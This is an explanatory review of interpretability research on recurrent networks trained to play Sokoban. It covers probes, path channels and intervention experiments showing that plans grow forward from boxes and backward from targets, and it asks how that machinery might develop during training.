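# How Sokoban-playing recurrent networks come to plan forward from boxes and backward from targets during training

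## The game, the networks and the question of order

Sokoban is a puzzle video game, created by Hiroyuki Imabayashi in 1981, in which the player pushes boxes around a walled warehouse until every box is on a marked target square. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to test planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a fairly ordinary neural network to play it well by trial and error alone, without giving it the rules or any procedure for looking ahead. Later researchers examined the insides of two networks of the same design and found that both hold something like a route for each box. These routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

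It is much less clear how training produces this arrangement. A network starts with random weights and develops the machinery for building routes at some point during millions of training moves. There is little evidence about which parts of that machinery develop first, or whether the network learns cruder rules of thumb before any of them.

### Why Sokoban rewards looking ahead

On each turn the agent, which the network controls, moves one square up, down, left or right. If a box is on that square, the agent pushes it one square further in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes.

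That last rule means some mistakes can't be undone. To push a box left, the agent has to stand on its right. A box in a corner can therefore never leave it, and a box against a wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it, since the agent would have to stand inside the wall. If no free target lies along that wall, the level can't be solved, although play continues. Other traps are harder to spot. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a corridor with a box right next to it, while a second box and its target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built 200 test levels on this pattern in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Trained networks do fall into such traps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes one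 that sometimes makes a level unsolvable when it gets no extra time to compute.

In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. His proof concerns boards of unlimited size, but the boards in these experiments are small, and a conventional solver takes from a few seconds to 15 minutes to find the shortest solution to one.

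In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the network receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. The median solution to a training level takes 30 steps, so at the start of such a level the final 10 points are worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4. A push that earns 1 point but makes the level unsolvable therefore loses more than it gains. But the 1 point comes immediately after the push, so it is much easier for the network to learn from. The network could therefore learn a short-sighted rule early in training, though the rewards alone don't prove that it does.

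The levels come from Boxoban, a computer-generated collection released by Guez and colleagues. Every level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is wall, which leaves 8×8 squares for play. The *unfiltered* set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, all taken directly from the generator. The *medium* set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. To make it, Guez and colleagues trained a small one-layer network, wiped its memory before every move, and kept only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The *hard* set has 3,332 levels that a larger network, with its memory intact, failed to solve in ten attempts.

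The network with the wiped memory still solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, even though it could not have carried a plan from one move to the next. A high score on unfiltered levels is therefore weak evidence that a network carries plans between moves. The medium and hard levels are a better test.

### How the network computes

Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its working memory is a stack of grids with the same layout as the board, each holding one number for every square. Each grid is called a *channel*. One channel might hold high numbers on squares with targets, and another on squares where a box is due to move left.

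The network updates these grids by *convolution*. To get the new number for a square, it takes a weighted sum of the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, over all the input channels. Writing x for the old channels, y for a new one and (r, s) for a square:

y(r, s) = b + Σⱼ Σₐ,ₑ Kⱼ(a, e) · xⱼ(r + a, s + e), with a and e each running over −1, 0 and 1.

Here b is a constant and Kⱼ is a *kernel*, the 3×3 grid of learned weights that determines how channel j influences the new channel. The same kernel applies at every square, so what the network learns about one part of the board applies to all of it. A kernel whose only non-zero weight is on the left-hand neighbour copies a pattern one square to the right. Applying it repeatedly while keeping the old marks would draw a line across the board.

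A DRC is also *recurrent*: it feeds its own earlier results back in as input. Each layer is a convolutional version of the long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent design in which learned gates control what enters the memory, what stays and what leaves. In the notation of Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, each layer computes, square by square,

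c(new) = f · c(old) + i · j, and then h = o · tanh(c(new)).

The cell state c and the output h together make up the layer's *hidden state*. The gates f and j lie between 0 and 1, while i and o lie between −1 and 1, so a channel can carry negative marks as well as positive ones. The network computes all four by convolution from three inputs: an encoded version of the current picture, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own previous output. (The bottom layer takes the top layer's last output in place of a layer below.)

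One pass through all the layers is a *tick*. In the name DRC(D, N), D is the number of layers and N is the number of ticks per move. DRC(3,3), the version that did best across the tasks Guez and colleagues tried, has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer has its own weights, which stay the same from tick to tick. The hidden state carries over between moves, so the network can continue work it began before an earlier move. Each layer outputs 32 channels, for a total of 96.

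A 3×3 kernel reaches only adjoining squares, so information travels at most one square per convolution, or about nine squares per move if every layer passes it on. Plans spread more slowly in practice. On a 20×20 test board, Taufeeque and colleagues saw them reach 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

The limit of one square per convolution is only approximate. The encoder that reads the picture also has kernels, and in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues the combined route from picture to gate covers a 9×9 patch, four squares in each direction. Guez and colleagues also added a shortcut called pool-and-inject, which takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a weighted mix of them to every square at the next tick. This can signal that a mark exists somewhere, but not where, so a detailed route longer than a few squares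 still has to grow piece by piece. When they removed the shortcut, the network learned markedly more slowly at first but ended up just as good.

After the last tick, a small conventional network takes the top layer's output for all squares at once and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. Training adjusts the weights to make moves more probable when they turn out better than the estimate. This is *model-free* reinforcement learning, because the procedure neither gives the network a simulator of the game nor trains it to predict the next board.

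With this method, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered test levels after 20 million environment steps (moves in the game) and 99% after a billion, compared with 25% and 92% for a plain convolutional network. Guez and colleagues also made trained DRCs compute without moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and these *thinking steps* raised the share of medium levels solved by about 5%. They took an openly behaviourist view of planning, in which a planner should generalise to new layouts, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. The DRC did all three, but these results don't show what the network computes during the extra time.

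### The two trained networks

Nearly everything known about how these planners work internally comes from two DRC(3,3) networks. Bush and colleagues trained one, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained the other, which they studied in 2024 and again in 2025.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbolic 8×8 board; each square is in one of seven states | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square; 8×8 playable |
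| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training levels | 900,000 unfiltered | 900,000 unfiltered |
| Training length | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The network of Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues reported about 2 million for theirs, but confirmed privately that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were misprints.

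The differences in the table make it risky to compare the two networks by step count. Fifty million steps is a fifth of the first network's training run and a fortieth of the second's. Both runs shrink the size of each weight update steadily from the same starting value to roughly zero, so by that point the updates are a fifth smaller in the first network and hardly any smaller in the second. The penalty per step also differs tenfold. A 120-step episode loses 1.2 points in the first scheme and 12 in the second, which puts far more pressure on the second network to finish quickly. There is no strong reason to expect a mechanism that appears at 20 million steps in one network to appear at 20 million in the other. The order in which mechanisms appear is more likely to carry over than the timing, though that is also a guess.

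### Plans, planning and search

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can decode the future actions from the network's current state, and if changing that state changes the plan to match. The second condition is needed because a simple model can also decode information that the network holds but never uses.

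Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They leave open how the agent makes the predictions, since a model-free agent has no separate model of the world. They conclude that their network meets this definition. Their evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker than their evidence for the other two conditions, and consists of examples in which the network replaces a tempting but impossible route with a longer one that works.

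In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined *search* as generating several whole or partial plans, estimating how each would turn out, and choosing the best. They doubted, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does this. They could not find a stored value for each candidate plan, and the number of thinking steps a level needed did not track the number of positions a conventional solver had to examine. In 2025 they partly reversed that judgement. They broke a search algorithm into four components (a representation of states, a model of which state follows from which action, a rule for what to explore next, and a value by which to choose) and matched parts of the trained network to each, though they still preferred the phrase "planning-like". Whether the network searches depends on how strictly one defines the word, but the definition doesn't affect how its routes grow or when in training they began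 to.

*Bidirectional search* ordinarily runs one search forward from the starting position and another backward from the goal until the two meet. If every position offers three continuations and the solution is ten moves long, a forward search may have to examine some 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, whereas two five-move searches examine about 2 × 3⁵, or 486, in total. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to this method in their network. But a textbook search for Sokoban works through arrangements of the whole board, while the network extends paths for individual boxes, several at a time, over a shared map.

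### Three possible orders

By the end of training, a DRC(3,3) can extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, stop them at obstacles, and choose one when several compete. These abilities could have developed in at least three ways.

The parts may form together. A path that grows from a target is of little use unless something connects it to a box, and a mechanism for choosing between paths cannot help until there are paths. If the parts depend on one another this closely, they should strengthen over the same period of training.

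They may instead form in stages. Forward extension might work for millions of steps before backward extension appears, or both might work before the network can reliably choose between rival paths. *Checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved partway through training, would then have one part but not another.

Local heuristics may instead come first. A local heuristic picks a move from nearby features of the board without building a path from box to target. An example is "push the box if the next square is a target". An early network that used such heuristics would solve levels in which the obvious push is right and fail those in which it is a mistake. Further training might extend the heuristic, so that a mark which once covered only the squares beside a target spreads across the board. Or it might replace the heuristic with separate machinery while the old rule fades. These two possibilities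 are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, since the network gets better at hard levels in both cases. Distinguishing them would require following the same weights from checkpoint to checkpoint.

This last possibility is compatible with either of the others, because a planner that comes after a heuristic could still develop all at once or piece by piece. Distinguishing the cases requires measuring each part separately at many checkpoints. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues have both examined checkpoints, but neither group has published separate timings for forward and backward extension.

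## Evidence from probes on trained networks: plans that grow from both ends

On an 8×8 board, the cell state of a trained DRC(3,3) holds 6,144 unlabeled numbers. To look for a plan among them, Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. Their probes are linear, meaning that they score each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and pick the answer with the highest score. A linear probe can compute very little on its own, so if it can predict from the activations where a box will go, the network has probably worked that out already.

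### Two maps of the future

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on nearby squares, and a DRC's channels have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would store its plan as a map of what will happen on each square. They defined two concepts, each of which labels every square up, down, left, right or never.

The *box push direction* of a square is the direction a box will move when it next leaves the square. The *agent approach direction* is the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto the square. Either label is "never" if the event won't happen before the episode ends.

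Here is a small board with no inner walls, where the agent (A) must push a box (B) to a target (T). One solution is right, down, right, up, up. The other two grids show the labels at the start, where a dot means "never".

```
Board        Box push     Agent approach
. . T .      . . . .      . . . .
. . . .      . . ↑ .      . . ↑ .
A B . .      . → ↑ .      . → ↑ .
. . . .      . . . .      . ↓ → .
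```

The first move pushes the box right. The agent then walks down and right to get below the box, and these steps add labels only to the agent's grid. The last two moves push the box up. The target is labeled "never" because no box leaves it. The two grids have the same label on each square the box is pushed from, because the agent enters that square in the same direction as the box leaves it.

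The labels change as play goes on. After the first move, the box's old square switches from "right" to "never" in both grids. If a box will cross the same square twice, the label covers only the next crossing. Since the labels depend on what the network does later, researchers can fill them in only after the episode has ended. An accurate probe therefore predicts what the network will do, even when that is a mistake. Behaviour changes during training, so Bush and colleagues had to train new probes for each checkpoint they examined.

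### How much the probes can read

They trained separate probes for each of the three layers, using the cell state after the last tick of each move. A 1×1 probe labels a square from the 32 numbers stored at that square and has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also uses the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from 1,000 episodes on other levels. For comparison, they trained probes of the same two shapes on the raw board, because a probe might learn to predict some pushes from the layout alone.

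Accuracy would be a poor measure here because most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could do well by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five labels. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that label) and recall (the fraction of squares with that label that it finds). For example, the 1×1 baseline for box pushes has an F1 score of 0.96 on "never" but zero on up, down and left, so its macro F1 is 0.25.

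| Macro F1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

All three layers hold both maps, and the box map is clearer. Bush and colleagues also conclude that the network stores each label at its own square, because adding the neighbouring squares helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes on the network. That seems roughly right, but for box pushes in the third layer, adding the neighbours roughly halves the gap to a perfect score, so some of the information about a square is stored at the squares next to it.

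Probes that only had to predict whether a box would leave a square, and not in which direction, scored only slightly higher, which suggests that the network stores the directions too. Probes were somewhat less accurate at predicting the direction in which a box arrives on a square, or in which the agent leaves it, than at predicting the original pair of labels.

A plan could also take the form of a timed list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on up to ten. Such an action depends on the whole board, so each probe read a layer's entire cell state and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. These probes still did only modestly better than similar probes on the raw board, and Bush and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. Their result rules out only a list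 that a linear probe can read, so the network could still encode one nonlinearly. Such a list would provide information missing from the map, which shows where each box will go but not which box will go first.

### Watching a route form

A 1×1 probe labels each square without information from the squares around it, so if its arrows form an unbroken route from a box to a target, the probe can't have connected them. Bush and colleagues found that the arrows usually form such routes, with some gaps and errors, especially in the agent's own path when it walks without pushing anything. They then decoded the box map at successive moves, or at successive ticks within a move, to see how the routes formed.

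Some routes grow forward. An arrow appears on a box's square, and more arrows then appear ahead of it until the route reaches a target. Others grow backward. The first arrows appear next to a target, and the route lengthens away from it towards a box, while the arrows themselves still point the way the box will travel. In one level, a route from the lower-right target took from the first tick to the fifth to reach the lower-right box. In another, a route growing forward from a box ran into a piece that had been growing back from a target, and the two joined. (The paper's caption and running text disagree about which of two pictures shows which direction. Going by the caption, the backward route grows over several moves and the forward one over several ticks.)

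The network can also extend several routes at the same time, because a convolution updates every square at once. In one example, the routes from the two topmost targets both grow backward during the second tick.

The network also replaces routes that won't work. In one level, the decoded map at first shows a box taking the shortest route to a target, through a corridor. Pushing the box in would block the corridor, and the agent could never reach the side it has to push from next, or another box beyond. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In another level, the map shows two boxes going to the same target for the first three ticks, although one of them can't go anywhere else. Over the next two ticks, the other box gets a new route to a free target.

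Bush and colleagues altered some levels during play to see whether the map would change. When they added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop updating them. Routes also formed on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards with no agent to carry them out. In some of the levels without an agent, the finished plan later faded, and nobody has explained why.

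Bush and colleagues give five further examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth, all on levels they built by hand to make the routes easy to see. They don't count how often each kind occurs on ordinary levels. The examples are therefore good evidence that routes can grow from either end, but we can't tell from them how much of the network's planning works that way.

The probe pictures also cannot show on their own that a plan spreads from square to square, because they display only the top-scoring label for each square. If the evidence for a whole route built up on every square at once, but reached the threshold slightly sooner near the target, the picture would look just like a route spreading backward. Ruling this out requires finding a mechanism in the weights that carries activity from one square to the next.

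We also can't infer from how a plan grows within a level which direction of planning the network learned first. A network could learn to extend plans backward from targets late in training and still do so on the first tick of every level from then on.

### More time, better plans

If routes grow piece by piece, the decoded map should improve while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and measured the map's macro F1 after each tick. It rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

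Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their own network in 2024. They also measured plan length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at a box, and this also grew during the thinking steps. Neither measure separates forward growth from backward growth. A correct arrow counts the same towards macro F1 at either end of a route. The chain length excludes any piece growing back from a target until it connects to a box, when the total jumps.

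### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To check that the network uses these maps, Bush and colleagues edited them. A trained 1×1 probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each label. Adding that list to the cell state g at a square,

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w,

pushes the network towards treating the square as if it had that label.

Bush and colleagues used two types of level, each with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by two paths. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by two routes. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, giving 200 per type.

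At every step, the edit added the "never" label along the short route. It also added a directional label to a single square. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, this was the first square of the long path, and the directional label stayed until the agent stepped onto it. In the Box-Shortcut levels, it was the fourth box's starting square, and the label stayed until the agent pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. The control repeated the edits with random lists of weights of about the same size.

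| Solved the long way | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits work, and they work best in the final layer. Random edits to agent paths also succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely between sets of random weights, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points. Disturbing the short path in almost any way is sometimes enough to send the agent round the other side. Box routes in the final layer give the clearest comparison, because random edits there succeeded only 4.1% of the time.

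An edit had little effect if the added weights were too small, but weights that were too large pushed the activations outside their normal range and lowered the success rate. Marking more squares of the long route made weak edits work better but strong ones work worse.

When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" labels, success fell in both types of level, but much more for agent paths than for box routes. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, and that the agent's path depends more on which squares to avoid. For a box route, the directional label covered only the square where the box started. In the examples they show, the decoded map contained the whole long route after four moves, so the network had filled in the rest, which fits with forward extension from the box. They did not run the matching test of backward extension, which would add a directional label next to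 a target and check whether the network extended a route backward from it.

### A second network and harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3), but used the hard Boxoban levels, which a greedy player can't solve. Each probe took 192 numbers per square as input, covering the cell state and output of all three layers. They left out the first five steps of every episode, when the plan was still forming. The box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. The box probe predicted over 90% of the network's box moves correctly 50 steps in advance, which is longer than the whole solution to a typical training level. So the network also forms the box map on hard levels, although the pictures of it growing from both ends come only from easy or handcrafted ones.

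Their interventions were stricter too. Instead of offering the network a choice between two workable routes, they tried to change the direction of a single move at arbitrary points in hard levels. They made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the score of the chosen direction to a set value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

where p is the list of probe weights for that direction. They also set the scores of the other labels to zero. The box probe redirected the move in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were directions that would have made the level obviously unsolvable, and the network tended to resist those. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The agent probe managed only 7.1%, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

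That is far from the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues got by editing agent paths, but the networks, levels and edits all differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A small edit can decide between two good ways to walk to the boxes, but changing one mark on the agent's path won't alter where the agent has to stand to push a box in a certain direction. Bush and colleagues suspect something similar because the errors in their decoded maps are mostly in the agent's path. They think the network plans the box routes first and then fits the agent's movements around them.

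Even the box edits rarely had a lasting effect, and the network usually went back to a better plan once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening. They had changed only one square, and the rest of the hidden state still held the old route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later edited individual channels instead.

### What AI researchers missed

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI models could arrive at these findings by themselves. They gave a team of six language models a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms internal plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. The models could run experiments and share results, but had no web access. Du and Chung had divided the main findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts beforehand: four about probing, four about how plans form and change, and three about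 interventions.

Over three runs, the models recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11, or 75.8%. They did best on the probing results but did not discover that the network plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start.

This is a fairly weak check on the original work. Chung is an author of both papers, and the language models came out after Bush and colleagues had published, so the findings may have been in the models' training data. The check does support the basic approach, since the models often chose similar concepts to probe for. It did not independently confirm the two-ended growth, but the models' failure to find that growth is hardly evidence against it, because they generally had trouble getting from a successful probe to an account of the mechanism.

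### Other networks and another game

The same two maps appear in networks of other shapes. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks per move, and a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, each for 100 million steps. The DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. In the nine-layer network, the box map is clear only in the sixth to eighth layers, and the agent map only in the eighth and ninth. Editing box routes worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, although the probes were more accurate on the eighth. The eighth layer may hold a good copy of a plan that the network has already settled on.

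Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,1), the smallest version. Their box probe reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted the next few pushes well but did worse on distant ones, and the network itself did much worse on levels that need long plans.

The most informative comparison is with a ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained, a convolutional network that passes its input through 24 blocks of layers and keeps no memory between moves. Probes for box pushes improve until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path until about the sixteenth, which again suggests that the box routes come first. In one level, the decoded routes appear to grow forward from the lower-left boxes and backward from the upper-right targets, but from block to block instead of from tick to tick. Two-ended growth may therefore not depend on recurrence. The evidence is thin, however, because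 Bush and colleagues show only four levels, and in two of them the network had no working plan by the tenth block.

Bush and colleagues had less success with Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and power pills while ghosts chase it. A DRC(3,3) trained on it showed little sign of the agent approach map. Probes could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 moves, but they decoded the directions well only when they were also given the neighbouring squares. The decoded paths were usually connected and often led to a pill or an edible ghost, but large parts of them changed from one move to the next. Sokoban has obvious starting points at both ends of a route, and Bush and colleagues think it suits two-ended planning unusually well.

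In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) study how many layers a network needs at each move if it can carry unfinished work over to the next. They trained recurrent networks on Sokoban with a single pass through the layers per move, and probed a two-layer and a four-layer version for the agent's future moves. They set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted moves were correct, then measured what share of the actual moves each probe found. The four-layer network's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two played almost equally well. They interpret this as a sign that the shallower network makes up for planning less per move by continuing to plan over several moves. They give no results for box routes, so the comparison can't show whether a shallower network still builds its routes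 from both ends.

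## Evidence from single channels: where the plan is stored

A probe combines all the channels it reads, so it can show that the hidden state contains a plan without showing which channels hold it. Taufeeque and colleagues returned to their DRC(3,3) and found that they could read the plan from single channels, which they call *path channels*, without a trained classifier. Strong activation at a square in a path channel means that the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction.

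Studying single channels makes it easier to trace how planning develops. Bush and colleagues had to train new probes for every checkpoint, but a channel keeps its number throughout a training run. Once researchers know what a channel does at the end of training, they can look up its weights at earlier checkpoints, although the channel may have had a different role at that stage.

Here is the small board from the previous section again, with idealised versions of three path channels, where 1 is a mark and a dot is zero:

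```
Board        Box right    Box up       Agent up
. . T .      . . . .      . . . .      . . . .
. . . .      . . . .      . . 1 .      . . . .
A B . .      . 1 . .      . . 1 .      . . 1 .
. . . .      . . . .      . . . .      . . 1 .
```

The box goes right once and then up twice, so its route is split between two channels. Neither channel encodes that the push to the right comes first. The order follows from the layout, because the box starts on the square marked "right" and each push takes it to the next marked square. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, uses a similar example, a plan to go down and then right.

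### Sorting the 96 channels

The researchers examined every channel by hand. They watched its activity while the network played, guessed its purpose, and tested their guesses by editing activations. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the path-channel paper, divides the channels as follows.

| Group | Channels | What a mark shows |
|---|---|---|
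| Box movement | 20 | A box will move from this square in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from this square in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, on every square | 4 | The same move, copied across the board |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
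| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. There are three box channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Each direction has several channels partly for speed, because a route can grow by several squares in one tick if successive layers each have a channel for that direction.

The groups are spread unevenly over the layers. Of the 20 box channels, nine are in the bottom layer, seven in the middle and four at the top, while all eight next-action channels are in the top layer. This fits the probe results, which suggest that the network computes the box routes before the agent's movements.

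These are channels of the output h, whereas Bush and colleagues probed the cell state c. Taufeeque and colleagues chose h after testing the parts of the network one at a time. At the first tick of every move, they replaced the part being tested with its average value. Replacing the cell state lowered performance by 21%, and replacing the forget gate f lowered it by under 3%. The network solved no levels when they replaced h or any one of the other three gates. Most of what the network carries from one move to the next therefore goes through h. The cell state is usually similar to h, which is presumably why probes could read the plan there too.

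Many channels are shifted relative to the board, so a mark for one square sits one or two squares away. The researchers worked out each shift by trying offsets of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that best matched the network's later moves. If the network of Bush and colleagues has similar shifts, they could explain why probes that also read the neighbouring squares did slightly better. In some channels, the marks are negative. For example, channel 17 in the middle layer, one of the main box-down channels, becomes strongly negative on squares from which a box will move down.

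### Near and distant moves

Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions. For example, the first might go right from it in a few moves and the second down from it much later. Bush and colleagues probed for labels that cover only the next crossing, so this square's label would be "right". But the network also needs to store "down", and short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so it can't simply use them to mark both directions there.

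Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network keeps the later move in a separate channel. *Short-term* channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and *long-term* channels hold those from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The researchers mark seven of the 20 box channels as long-term, but only one of the 10 agent channels. In the example, the marks on the shared square change like this:

| Channel | Before the first box moves right | After it has moved |
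|---|---|---|
| Short-term right | Active | Off |
| Short-term down | Suppressed | Active |
| Long-term down | Active | Fades |

The change depends on the gates. When j is close to zero, almost nothing new enters a channel's cell state. Until the box is pushed right, a short-term right channel in the bottom layer makes a large negative contribution to j in the middle layer's short-term down channel. As a result, the short-term down channel stays inactive even though the long-term down channel keeps sending its signal.

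After the first push, the network receives a new picture of the board. The kernels that read it respond to the agent and boxes with the opposite sign to the plan's marks, which cancels the mark for the move just made. The suppression then ends, j rises, and the "down" mark moves into the short-term channel. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged over many such squares, except that the long-term mark for "up" does not fade after the transfer.

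The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well each channel predicts moves. It is the chance that a channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where its move will happen than on one where it won't. A useless channel scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. Short-term box channels score above 95% for the next 10 steps, and long-term ones predict later moves, up to 50 steps ahead, at about that level. Several short-term channels exceed 99% for the next move.

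The channels clearly contain the plan, but when a move is rare, marking the most active squares would still produce some mistakes, even with an AUC of 95%. If a box will go down from three of the 64 playable squares, each of those three will on average be less active than about three of the other 61.

### From plan to next move

To turn all these marks into one move by the agent, the network first copies the box routes into the agent channels, shifted by one square. In the example board, the "agent up" marks are the "box up" marks moved down one square, to where the agent has to stand to push the box.

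Taufeeque and colleagues traced one such copy in the weights. It goes from the box-down channel with negative marks to an agent-down channel, one square higher on the board. The negative marks make i and o negative in the receiving channel, while j stays positive. This makes the cell state negative, and multiplying its tanh by the negative o gives a positive mark. The corner weights of the same kernels have the opposite sign, which helps select one route when several run side by side.

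The copied marks cover only the pushes, not the agent's walk around the box. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in these walking routes and stop at boxes and the agent.

The top layer then picks out the first step over the three ticks of a move:

1. At the first tick, one channel marks where the agent is.
2. At the second, the four channels that represent the next action at the agent's square combine this mark with the agent's planned route. Some of their gates also subtract box marks from agent marks, which leaves activity only at the agent's square. A planned move in one direction counts against the other three, so one channel ends up strongly active.
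3. By the third, pooling has spread that activity over the whole board in the matching channel of the second set of four.

The small network at the end then reads the move from this second set. Pooling loses the mark's position, but by this stage only the direction matters. Taufeeque and colleagues think the small network probably estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels.

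That final network has about 0.8 million weights, well over half of the total, but it seems to do little of the planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple 135-parameter readout of the top layer, which matched the original on 77.9% of moves in medium levels. Because the readout works on boards of any size, they could also run the network on levels designed by people. It solved 221 of the 486 levels no larger than 10×10, and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The recurrent layers can therefore plan on boards much larger than any they trained on, though not reliably.

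### Wiping the carried-over state

A channel could predict future moves without being important for storing the plan, if the network recomputed the plan at every move. To test for this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier moves. They ran a second copy of the network on the previous picture alone, starting from a blank memory, and put its values into the chosen channels. Those channels then held only what the network could compute in a single move.

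| Channels wiped | Fall in medium levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because 37 channels are wiped in each. Wiping the path channels' memory does about four times as much damage as wiping the other channels', so most of the information the network needs to carry between moves is in the path channels. The other channels carry some of it too, since the 10.5% effect of wiping them is well outside the margin of error of about 2%.

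With all 59 path channels wiped, the network still solved about two fifths as many levels as before. It can rebuild part of a plan in the nine layers of computation before each move, and that is presumably enough for some levels. Guez and colleagues saw something similar on easier levels with their small memoryless network. The wiping experiment erased the forward and backward parts of routes together, so it does not show which depends more on memory.

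### Changing moves by editing channels

To check that the labels describe what the channels do, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations during 10,000 moves and tried to make the agent choose a different move. They counted an attempt as successful if they could get the agent to take any alternative move, as in the more generous count from their probe experiments.

| What they edited | Success |
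|---|---|
| Next action, on every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe, 2024 | 20.7% |

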